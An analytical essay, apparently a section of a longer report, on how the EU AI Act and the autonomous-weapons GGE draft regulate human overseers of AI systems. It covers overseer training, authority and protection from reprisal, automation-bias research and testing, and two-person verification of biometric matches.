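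Three senior officials must also review and approve most new autonomous weapons before they enter service. These officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. Commanders in the field must then use the weapon in line with that training. Certain defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need, but the duty to certify operators still applies in both cases.

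Neither the directive nor the AI Act sets a curriculum, an examination or a minimum number of training hours. The directive leaves the details to the services, which certify only that operators have had the training, so a poor course could still produce certified operators. The main difference is that the directive requires somebody above the operator's own unit to vouch for the training on each weapon. Under the Act, the deployer decides for itself whether its overseer is good enough, and an authority may investigate later.

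An operator also belongs to a chain of command. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states "should" operate autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of command as a measure of control, but under the part on accountability they "must" ensure that individuals are accountable, including by operating the weapons within such a chain.

Under the general rules in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, those commanders must make sure that their troops know their obligations. A superior is also responsible for a subordinate's breach if the superior knew of it, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. A commander who hears that an operator has been firing at vehicles without checking them therefore has a strong personal reason to intervene. But the rule covers breaches by human subordinates,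 not by weapons, and it may not apply when a well-meaning operator misreads a display. The December draft adds no special rule for such cases.

The Act's training requirement is therefore about as strong as the draft's, since neither specifies how much training is enough. The Act omits the responsible chain of command. It does not specify to whom the overseer reports, and it gives the overseer's manager no personal duties. Article 26(2) requires the manager to have training only if the manager is also an overseer.

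It makes sense that the Act sets no curriculum for overseers, because it covers lifts, exam marking and credit scoring, and no single course could prepare people for all of them. Many overseers, such as doctors, also belong to professions with their own examinations. Neither reason applies to the reporting line, since any deployer could record who the overseer answers to, along with what training the overseer has had on which system.

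### Four conditions for effective oversight

Qualifications alone do not make someone an effective overseer. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her objections by default.
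- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the risk and about how to reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars for hours while nothing happens may lose this through boredom.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour fails this condition, however skilled and attentive he is.

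Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Competence matters only because it makes the conditions more likely to be met, so it is not a separate condition. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree required depends on the system.

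| Condition | Article 14 | Article 26(2) | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Powers to override and stop: 4(d) and (e) | Authority | Whether the employer discourages their use |
| Epistemic access | Understanding and interpretation: 4(a) and (c), with help from 4(b) | Competence and training | Knowledge of the individual case |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias: 4(b), in part | Support, if it includes breaks and a manageable workload | Fatigue and monotony |
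| Fitting intentions | Almost nothing | Nothing express | Conflicts of interest and bad incentives |

The table differs from Sterz and colleagues on self-control. They think the powers to override and stop the system reflect the need for self-control as well as causal power. This seems generous, because being able to stop the system does not help a tired overseer stay alert. The deployer's duty to provide support is a better basis for self-control, since it can cover shift lengths and staffing, though the Act does not mention either.

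They find little about intentions in the Act, which regulates what people do and not why they do it. They add that its penalties give a strong incentive to comply. But the fines fall on providers and deployers, so they affect the overseer's intentions only if her employer passes the incentive on. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public authorities.

Although a law cannot dictate what overseers want, it can remove incentives to want the wrong outcome. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the two jobs conflict. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly prevent an employer from giving both jobs to the same person.

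### A caseworker who needs a signature

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency reviews 200 households a month that a fraud model has given a high score. The agency suspends a household's payments unless she overrides the score, and every override needs her manager's signature. An override rate above 5 per cent counts against her in her annual appraisal. In a typical month, 20 of the 200 scores are wrong, and she is skilled enough to spot all of them. Her target allows only 10 overrides (200 × 0.05), so she must either let 10 households lose their payments by mistake or accept a worse appraisal.

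Because of the signature rule, the caseworker can only propose an override, and the manager decides. This need not breach Article 26(2), because an agency may divide the authority between two people. But the manager is then an overseer too, and needs the competence, training and time to judge the files. If 15 caseworkers each send up 20 files a month and reviewing each one properly takes 10 minutes, the manager needs 50 hours a month for this alone. If the manager refuses any proposal that looks doubtful at a glance, the caseworker's override becomes a pseudo-option.

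The appraisal rule leaves the overseer's power to override intact. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and an override that costs her a pay rise is still a real option. The rule undermines her intentions, because the agency has given her a reason to leave errors alone. Sterz and colleagues describe a milder version of this effect, in which overseers who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they fear they cannot explain it well. The same obligation can also make people more careful, so a duty to give reasons is not bad in itself.

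The agency has reason to watch override rates, because a caseworker might override scores to help her friends or because she distrusts computers. Sterz and colleagues also mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed. But the agency cannot tell these caseworkers from a good one by the rate alone. Since about 10 per cent of the scores are wrong, a caseworker who never overrides should worry the agency as much as one who overrides 40 files. The agency could instead have an experienced colleague recheck a random sample of each caseworker's files, including those where she accepted the score, and appraise her on how often she was right.

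With both rules in place, the caseworker lacks the necessary authority, because she needs permission to act and is penalised for asking. If the agency dropped the signature requirement but kept the target, a lawyer could argue that she had authority on paper. A regulator would then do better to rely on the missing support, since an employer that penalises correct overrides can hardly claim to support the person who makes them.

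The agency also requires the signature for the wrong decision, because a caseworker needs permission to prevent harm but not to let it happen. A ship's captain might reasonably require permission only for the dangerous step, ordering that nobody fire at a slow aircraft without an officer's approval but allowing any operator to stop the firing at once. The agency could likewise require the manager's signature for each suspension, and let payments continue until the manager has signed.

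### Protection from reprisal

Overseers sometimes have to tell their employer that an expensive system is wrong. An override immediately causes the employer delay and extra work, while the harm from a missed error usually falls on an applicant or a patient. The employer also decides the overseer's pay, promotion and continued employment. This is the main argument for protecting overseers from reprisal, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 provides that protection.

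EU law protects people in similar positions. Under the GDPR, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The Platform Work Directive of October 2024, which covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, is a closer parallel. It requires these companies to have people who oversee automated decisions about workers and who have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. The wording is nearly the same as that of Article 26(2), which the same legislature wrote a few months earlier, but the directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

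The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. These rules would help the caseworker if she reported the agency's appraisal system to a regulator, but not if she only overrode 20 scores, because an override is not a report of a breach.

Employers can reply with Article 26(3), under which the duty to choose a suitable overseer is "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. They have practical reasons for wanting that freedom. A hospital must be able to remove an overseer who keeps stopping sound software, and should not have to win a court case first. In a small firm, oversight may take one employee two hours a week, and special protection could make it hard to change that employee's job for unrelated reasons. An overseer who expects to be dismissed might also override a few outputs to claim protection.

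These are reasons to keep the protection narrow. A rule could forbid penalties for overrides made in good faith and leave the employer free to choose its overseers, reassign them and dismiss them for poor work. Article 26(3) also helps the overseer, because it leaves the employer free to decide only how to carry out the provider's oversight measures. If the provider's instructions tell an agency to have a caseworker correct wrong scores, the agency does not implement that measure if it punishes her in her appraisal for correcting them.

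Member states can act before a court settles this. Article 2(11), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, allows them to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI, and to allow collective agreements that do the same. The wording is broad enough to include workers who oversee an AI system, though the drafters may have been thinking mainly of workers whom one assesses. A trade union could therefore negotiate a clause that keeps override rates out of appraisals. It would be harder to draft a clause against less visible reprisals, such as giving the worst shifts to the caseworker who overrides the system most often.

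## Automation bias and whether overseers catch errors

An overseer with good training and a supportive employer may still accept a wrong answer because it came from a computer. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that checks prescriptions. She makes an error of commission if she halves a dose on the software's recommendation, although the patient's notes show that the full dose is right. She makes an error of omission if the software fails to flag a dangerous combination of drugs and she misses it too, when she would have spotted it without the software.

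Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it.

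The result depends on the comparison with students who had no aid. A pharmacist who misses a dangerous drug combination may be tired or badly trained. Her mistake counts as automation bias only if the software made it more likely.

### Awareness in the Act, prevention in the weapons draft

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. The duty applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions they make, such as the pharmacist's software.

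This wording fits errors of commission better than errors of omission. The software's lack of a warning about the two drugs could count as an output, because the software had checked the prescription. It is less clear that the wording covers a pharmacist who has stopped reading patients' notes because the software usually finds the problems. A regulator should interpret the wording to cover her, since a missed danger can harm the patient as much as bad advice.

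The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS asks states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A separate paragraph covers unintended bias in the weapon and its data, such as software that mistakes civilians of one ethnic group for fighters more often than civilians of other groups. Neither paragraph lists any measures. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause on automation bias but wanted states to discuss what would prevent it.

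Read literally, the Act lets a provider comply by telling pharmacists about the bias, even if it continues to affect them, whereas the draft recommends reducing the bias. The Act is therefore weaker on this point, although its duty is binding, unlike the draft's recommendation.

The Act covers systems that only advise a person, but the draft leaves them out. Software that only proposes targets for a person to approve falls outside the official description of an autonomous weapon, even though people rely on a system's advice most directly when using such software, and so can over-rely on it. With an autonomous weapon, automation bias can affect the commander who decides to launch it or an operator who is supposed to watch it.

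The clause on automation bias probably survived in the September 2026 elements. At the Group's last session, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked the Group to keep the references to bias (United Nations transcript). On the afternoon before the adoption, Peru welcomed the revised draft's provisions on automation bias, but India wanted more discussion of the risk-mitigation measures, which included the clause (United Nations transcript for 3 September). Human Rights Watch later criticised the deletion of other passages. In a later summary, the chair mentioned risk-mitigation measures but not automation bias, so the wording may have changed (United Nations transcript).

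### What providers and deployers owe

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias.

They object that the duty falls on the provider, while automation bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The research they cite attributes the bias to many causes, including tiredness, personality, training, workload, task difficulty, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but very few of these causes.

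Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than show an on-screen warning about automation bias. On their reading, the provider must check whether its measures make overseers aware of the bias. If awareness does not help enough, the provider must also take proportionate steps, based on current research, to reduce the bias itself.

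This reading would bring the Act close to the weapons draft, but it is only partly convincing. Paragraph 4(b) mentions only awareness, and a provider cannot shorten a pharmacist's shift. The argument is stronger for things the provider controls, such as the display. If the provider's own trials show that pharmacists approve almost anything displayed in green, it can hardly keep the green display, add a warning and call the oversight effective.

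Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that it requires deployers as well to make overseers aware of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes. A hospital pharmacy would then have to cover the bias in its training. It is less certain that the pharmacy would also have to reduce the workload, because a lighter workload makes the bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it.

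Measures against automation bias can also make overseers too distrustful. People sometimes distrust a computer's advice even when it is better than a human's, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider could satisfy paragraph 4(b) by encouraging overseers to doubt everything. The deployer would then pay for unnecessary corrections, and some of the people affected would have correct decisions overturned. The Act may tolerate such mistakes because a person still makes the decision.

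Paragraph 4(b) also does not apply to some systems that can cause automation bias. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and under Article 6(3) a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk if, for example, it only compares completed human assessments with earlier patterns and is not meant to influence them without proper human review. A school might use such software to flag marks that look unusually generous, and the teacher could still lower a deserved mark because of the flag. The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before they claim it.

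Compliance with Article 14 does not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the agency's automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a loan refusal may still count as an automated decision even if the loan officer understands automation bias and has full power to depart from the score.

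### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic check for friendly aircraft. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the software. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

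Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it. The task force recommended more human oversight and control of the system's main actions.

The shootdowns are weaker evidence of automation bias than their frequent citation suggests. The Tornado's identification signal had failed and the battery had poor links to other units, so the battery's crew had little information to check the computer's classification against. Nobody can know whether a crew without the software would have held its fire. The inquiry does show that an army can train operators to rely too much on a system. Teaching the crew about automation bias would have done little when they were otherwise trained to trust the software.

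### Reports of 20-second checks in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, software that the Israeli army allegedly used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army had found in a sample that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

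The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot test the army's account or the allegation it denied.

If the officers' account is right, they knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong, so the problem was not a lack of awareness. Their check could reveal an error only if the person was a woman. Automation bias may have made this check feel adequate, but the more direct cause was that the organisation accepted the error rate and did not require a more thorough check. The Group's clause would not apply in any case, because a person approved each target. Article 14(4)(b) would at least apply to comparable civilian software, though an employer could meet its literal terms and still keep the 20-second check.

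### A survey experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and everyone could change their answer. The experimenters also varied how competent they made the adviser sound.

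People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described also affected whether people changed their answers.

The participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the effects may differ in size for a Patriot crew. But the pattern suggests that a short, basic course in AI could move people from distrust to over-reliance if it taught them only what AI can do.

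### Hiring, lending, medicine and public services

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. According to Wilson and colleagues, he also thought the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. His critique predates the Act's final text and today's AI systems. Later studies support much of it, though not uniformly.

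The most relevant study for the Act is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias in the final choices, though participants' own prejudices still affected those choices. In interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness. The study also identified a need for guidance on when to override the system.

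Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose among similarly qualified job applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, people also favoured that race in up to 90 per cent of cases. The advice influenced some people even though they thought it was poor. The design isolates automation bias well because it includes decisions without AI, but the participants were not professional recruiters.

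Professional experience partly protects people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

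Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trained doctors were therefore still vulnerable to wrong advice, but the experiment cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group and no group without AI.

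Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 that participants in two Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions, with 605 and 904 people, followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. This only partly conflicts with the other results, because the experiments compared the algorithm's advice with human advice, not with deciding alone. People may defer too readily to any adviser who seems competent. If so, a rule on oversight has to address that deference whether or not computers make it worse.

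Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies. As Wilson and colleagues report, people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance on decision tasks but improved it on creative ones. It also helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, which implies that a human check could lower average accuracy more often as AI systems improve.

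Defenders of Article 14 can reasonably answer that its purpose is to reduce risks rather than to maximise average accuracy. A pharmacist who causes 20 needless phone calls to doctors but stops one fatal prescription lowers the pharmacy's average accuracy and still serves that purpose. But this answer assumes that she catches the fatal prescription, and in the hiring and lending experiment the overseers did not prevent the harm they were there to prevent.

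### Whether awareness reduces the bias

In a 2000 flight-simulator study, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt trained some participants specifically about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, but not errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A likely reason is that wary people can check an instruction they receive, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem the system missed. Such training could therefore help a pharmacist question an odd dose, but would help less with a dangerous drug combination that the software never mentioned.

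Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested a different kind of awareness. Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, which made them 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes. The effect is useful but small compared with the influence of the biased advice, and the test addressed participants' own associations, not their reliance on computers.

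Other measures work on what people do rather than on what they know about themselves:

- **Accountability.** In another simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.
- **Experience of failure.** Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) let some trainees experience rare failures of an automated aid before a simulated process-control task. They checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some over-reliance remained. The study had only 24 participants.
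- **Deciding first.** Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by requiring their own answer before they could see the computer's. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply adding explanations did. But people liked them least when they worked best.

Explanations may not reduce automation bias. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists over-reliance among the side effects of transparency and explainability. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The paper also criticises the Act for having no provisions on how long people may spend overseeing a system, although vigilance declines during long periods of monitoring.

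The provider and the pharmacy would have to share responsibility for these measures, as Laux and Ruschemeier propose. The provider can design the software so that the pharmacist enters her own assessment before seeing its advice. The pharmacy can hold her accountable for accuracy, which is safer than counting her overrides, and can let her practise with faulty advice. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that correcting the system itself may help more than any of these measures.

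### A checklist or an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether oversight meets Article 14. One is a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is cheap, and even a small firm could use one. But a pharmacy, for example, could meet every item on the list and still have pharmacists who approve whatever the software approves.

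The alternative is to observe whether overseers catch errors. Suppose two pharmacists each review 1,000 prescriptions that software has approved. Testers have planted a dangerous mistake in 40 of them, and the other 960 are sound.

| Result | Pharmacist A | Pharmacist B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions stopped, out of 40 | 30 (75 per cent) | 38 (95 per cent) |
| Sound prescriptions stopped, out of 960 | 10 (1 per cent) | 288 (30 per cent) |

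Pharmacist B catches more of the planted mistakes, but she also delays treatment for 288 patients who should have had their medicine. A test therefore has to measure both missed mistakes and needless delays. Which pharmacist does better depends on how much harm the mistakes and the delays cause.

The table does not yet show how much of Pharmacist A's failure is automation bias. To find out, the testers could give her 40 comparable dangerous prescriptions without the software's approval. If she stops 36 of them, or 90 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when the software approves them, the wrong approvals account for the difference of 15 percentage points. The remaining 10 per cent are mistakes she makes even without the software. The testers could use the same method to test a warning about automation bias, which makes oversight more effective only if pharmacists who see it stop more dangerous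 prescriptions than those who do not.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are expensive and require expertise. Small tests are also imprecise. If a pharmacist catches 75 per cent of 40 planted mistakes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent. The results may not apply to another pharmacy, and it is unclear whether a test needs repeating after every software update or change of staff. People who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, particularly if mistakes are far more common in the test than at work. Hiding planted mistakes among real prescriptions would be more realistic, but someone would have to stop any that the pharmacist missed from reaching patients.

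Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to test an overseer's judgement against. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the system misses the target. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, because selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's figure, and a court would look at the context, so a tester could not simply mark the overseer's judgement as wrong.

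Proving automation bias after something has gone wrong is harder still. One bad decision does not prove it, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the system's records. Time stamps showing approvals every few seconds would be useful evidence, but an expert would have to infer the bias from them.

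Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. That is sensible for a small deployer, but too lenient for the provider of a system that can seriously harm people, because the checklist can give a clear pass when the oversight does not work. Such a provider can spread the cost of one good experiment across its many customers. Those customers could then run smaller checks under their own workloads, using the kind of test mode with deliberate errors that the Spanish regulator AESIA recommends.

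Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require an experiment for every high-risk system. They propose that the European standards for the Act should at least refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. A provider could then no longer rely on a type of warning that research had shown not to work. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, because its designers can always explain afterwards why it was the best available.

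## Two-person verification

One way to guard against an overseer trusting a wrong answer is to ask a second person. The AI Act requires this only for remote biometric identification systems. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 14(5), the deployer may take "no action or decision" on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

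Suppose a football club's cameras compare everyone at the gates with photographs of 200 banned supporters. (The Danish club Brøndby introduced such a system in 2019.) When the software reports a match, a steward may not turn the person away until two people have each checked it. Because the rule covers actions as well as decisions, it probably also stops the steward from taking the person aside to ask for identification before those checks. The rule doesn't require anyone to check whether the software has missed a banned supporter.

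The rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*. The recital allows the two people to work for different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator. The checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic logging of both may be enough. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record who verified a match, but not what they looked at or for how long.

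The rule does not cover a passport gate or a fingerprint scanner, because the person being scanned takes an active part. According to Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*, member states put the word "remote" back into the draft in October 2022, after realising that fingerprints would otherwise come under the Act.

### The exception for police and border authorities

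The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are the main users of remote biometric identification, partly because data protection law already forbids most private uses. The exception could therefore remove most of the check's practical effect. It could also cover a security company that runs station cameras for the police, because the Act's definition of law enforcement, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes activities on behalf of the authorities. A football club that enforces its own bans would normally still need the two-person check.

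The exception applies only if EU or national law treats the two-person rule as disproportionate. Otherwise, the police will need two people from December 2027, like everyone else. The Act does not specify how explicit such a law must be. A government might argue that an existing police code is enough if it lets one officer act on a match. The better reading is that the law must address the two-person check, because a legislature cannot have judged the requirement disproportionate without considering it.

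It is hard to tell which states have used the exception, because Article 14(5) does not require them to notify the Commission when they adopt a law that uses it. A state that allows its police to use live face recognition, by contrast, must notify the Commission of the law within 30 days of adopting it. Compiling a complete list would mean searching the police, migration and border laws of all 27 member states. States that want the exception also still have a year before the rule takes effect.

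The usual arguments for calling the rule disproportionate are staffing and delay. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night, but the recital allows the second person to work elsewhere. The second check can also take little time. In the earlier example of one railway station for one day, the software produced about ten false matches, so a second reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need less than an hour.

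Delay is a stronger argument against requiring a second check when a match suggests that somebody is about to detonate a bomb. But this justifies an exception for emergencies, not for asylum offices or searches of last month's footage. A national law could let one officer act immediately in an emergency and require the second check as soon as possible afterwards.

### How the exception entered the Act

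The two-person clause in the Commission's original proposal did not contain the word "separately" and had no exception. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the exception. Its fourth compromise draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), extended an exception from the "4-eyes principle" to law enforcement and immigration authorities as well, so an earlier draft must already have exempted somebody, probably border control.

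Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act* cites a report that Germany had called around that time for looser requirements in policing, migration, asylum and border control. The commentary objects that standards should be particularly high in these areas because the people affected are less able to defend themselves. This is a good argument against the exception, but the German request is only circumstantial evidence of the exception's origin.

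When the Council of the European Union adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, the clause contained both "separately" and an exception for all four areas. It did not require the two reviewers to have any particular competence, training or authority. Parliament added that requirement in its June 2023 position.

In October 2023, the Council of the European Union circulated a note on a possible deal with Parliament over policing. It suggested accepting all of the Council's exceptions for law enforcement except two, on a public register of AI systems and on the EU's large databases for policing and migration. The passage does not discuss the two-person rule separately, so the exception to that rule seems to have survived as part of a wider bargain, not because anyone showed that a second reviewer would be too burdensome.

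### Two people at a nuclear weapon

The best-known two-person rule is military. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. For example, a guard who knows nothing about the wiring cannot be the second person while a technician connects cables, because the guard could not tell if the technician chose the wrong one.

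Two-person verification is meant to prevent "a lone individual" from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). The instruction also requires team members to pass a screening for personal reliability. A 2013 Department of Defense directive bars people with access to one category of especially sensitive weapons information from teams that could reach a weapon. In missile silos, a launch requires two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to the reference entry *Two-man rule*.

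Two-person rules for weapons guard against a rogue or careless team member, while Article 14(5) guards against a machine's mistake, so the two people need to work differently. Weapons technicians have to stand together and watch each other, but two people checking a face match do better if neither knows what the other has decided.

The nuclear rule gives little protection when both people receive the same false information. Two launch officers who believe a forged order will both turn their keys, which is why the military also requires authentication of the order. The rule also doesn't provide a second opinion on whether to use nuclear weapons, since the Department of Defense recognises the president as the sole authority for that decision. A false face match is more like the forged order than the careless technician, because both reviewers see the same convincing mistake.

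The exceptions also differ. A nuclear team may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security. The Air Force specifies that war exercises do not count as emergencies. The AI Act lets a legislature permanently exempt a whole field of government work.

The main accounts of meaningful human control have no two-person rule, so Article 14(5) goes further than they do, though only for remote biometric identification. Its rule is not a preserved or weakened version of a demand from the Geneva debate.

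### How much a second check helps

Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts a false match with probability *p*. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, both accept it with probability *p*². If they tend to be wrong about the same matches, their errors have a positive correlation *r*, and the probability is higher:

P(both accept) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

At *r* = 0 the second term disappears. At *r* = 1 the reviewers always make the same mistakes, and the formula reduces to *p*, so the second reviewer adds nothing. The table shows the results for *p* = 0.2.

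| Reviewers | Chance of accepting a false match | Accepted out of 1,000 false matches |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 per cent | 200 |
| Two, *r* = 0 | 4 per cent | 40 |
| Two, *r* = 0.25 | 8 per cent | 80 |
| Two, *r* = 0.5 | 12 per cent | 120 |
| Two, *r* = 1 | 20 per cent | 200 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore triples the number of false matches that pass both checks, even though neither reviewer has become any less accurate.

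Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Suppose the software produces 300 false matches, of which 100 are close lookalikes and 200 look quite unlike the suspect. Each reviewer accepts a lookalike 60 per cent of the time and never accepts the others. One reviewer then accepts 60 of the 300, or 20 per cent. Two reviewers working in separate buildings both accept 36 (100 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 12 per cent. This is the result for *r* = 0.5, and the correlation comes entirely from the pictures.

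Face recognition makes this problem worse because it searches for lookalikes. A witness who picks the wrong person from a crowd may choose someone who only vaguely resembles the culprit. Software that searches a million photographs returns the most similar faces, so its false matches are the ones people find hardest to reject.

If both reviewers see the software's similarity score, a high score can make them both more lenient about the same match. This raises *r* and may also raise *p*.

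The second check also increases the number of correct matches that are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct matches, one reviewer loses 10 out of 100, but two independent reviewers who must both agree lose 19 (100 − 100 × 0.9 × 0.9). These extra losses matter little at a football ground but more in a search for a kidnapped child. The Act still requires the second check because the rule exists to protect people from incorrect matches.

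### How well people match faces

Most people are good at recognising friends but poor at comparing strangers' faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a second test they did no better than students, and experienced officers were no more accurate than new ones. If two reviewers each accepted 14 per cent of false matches, both would accept about 2 per cent if their errors were independent, and about 8 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

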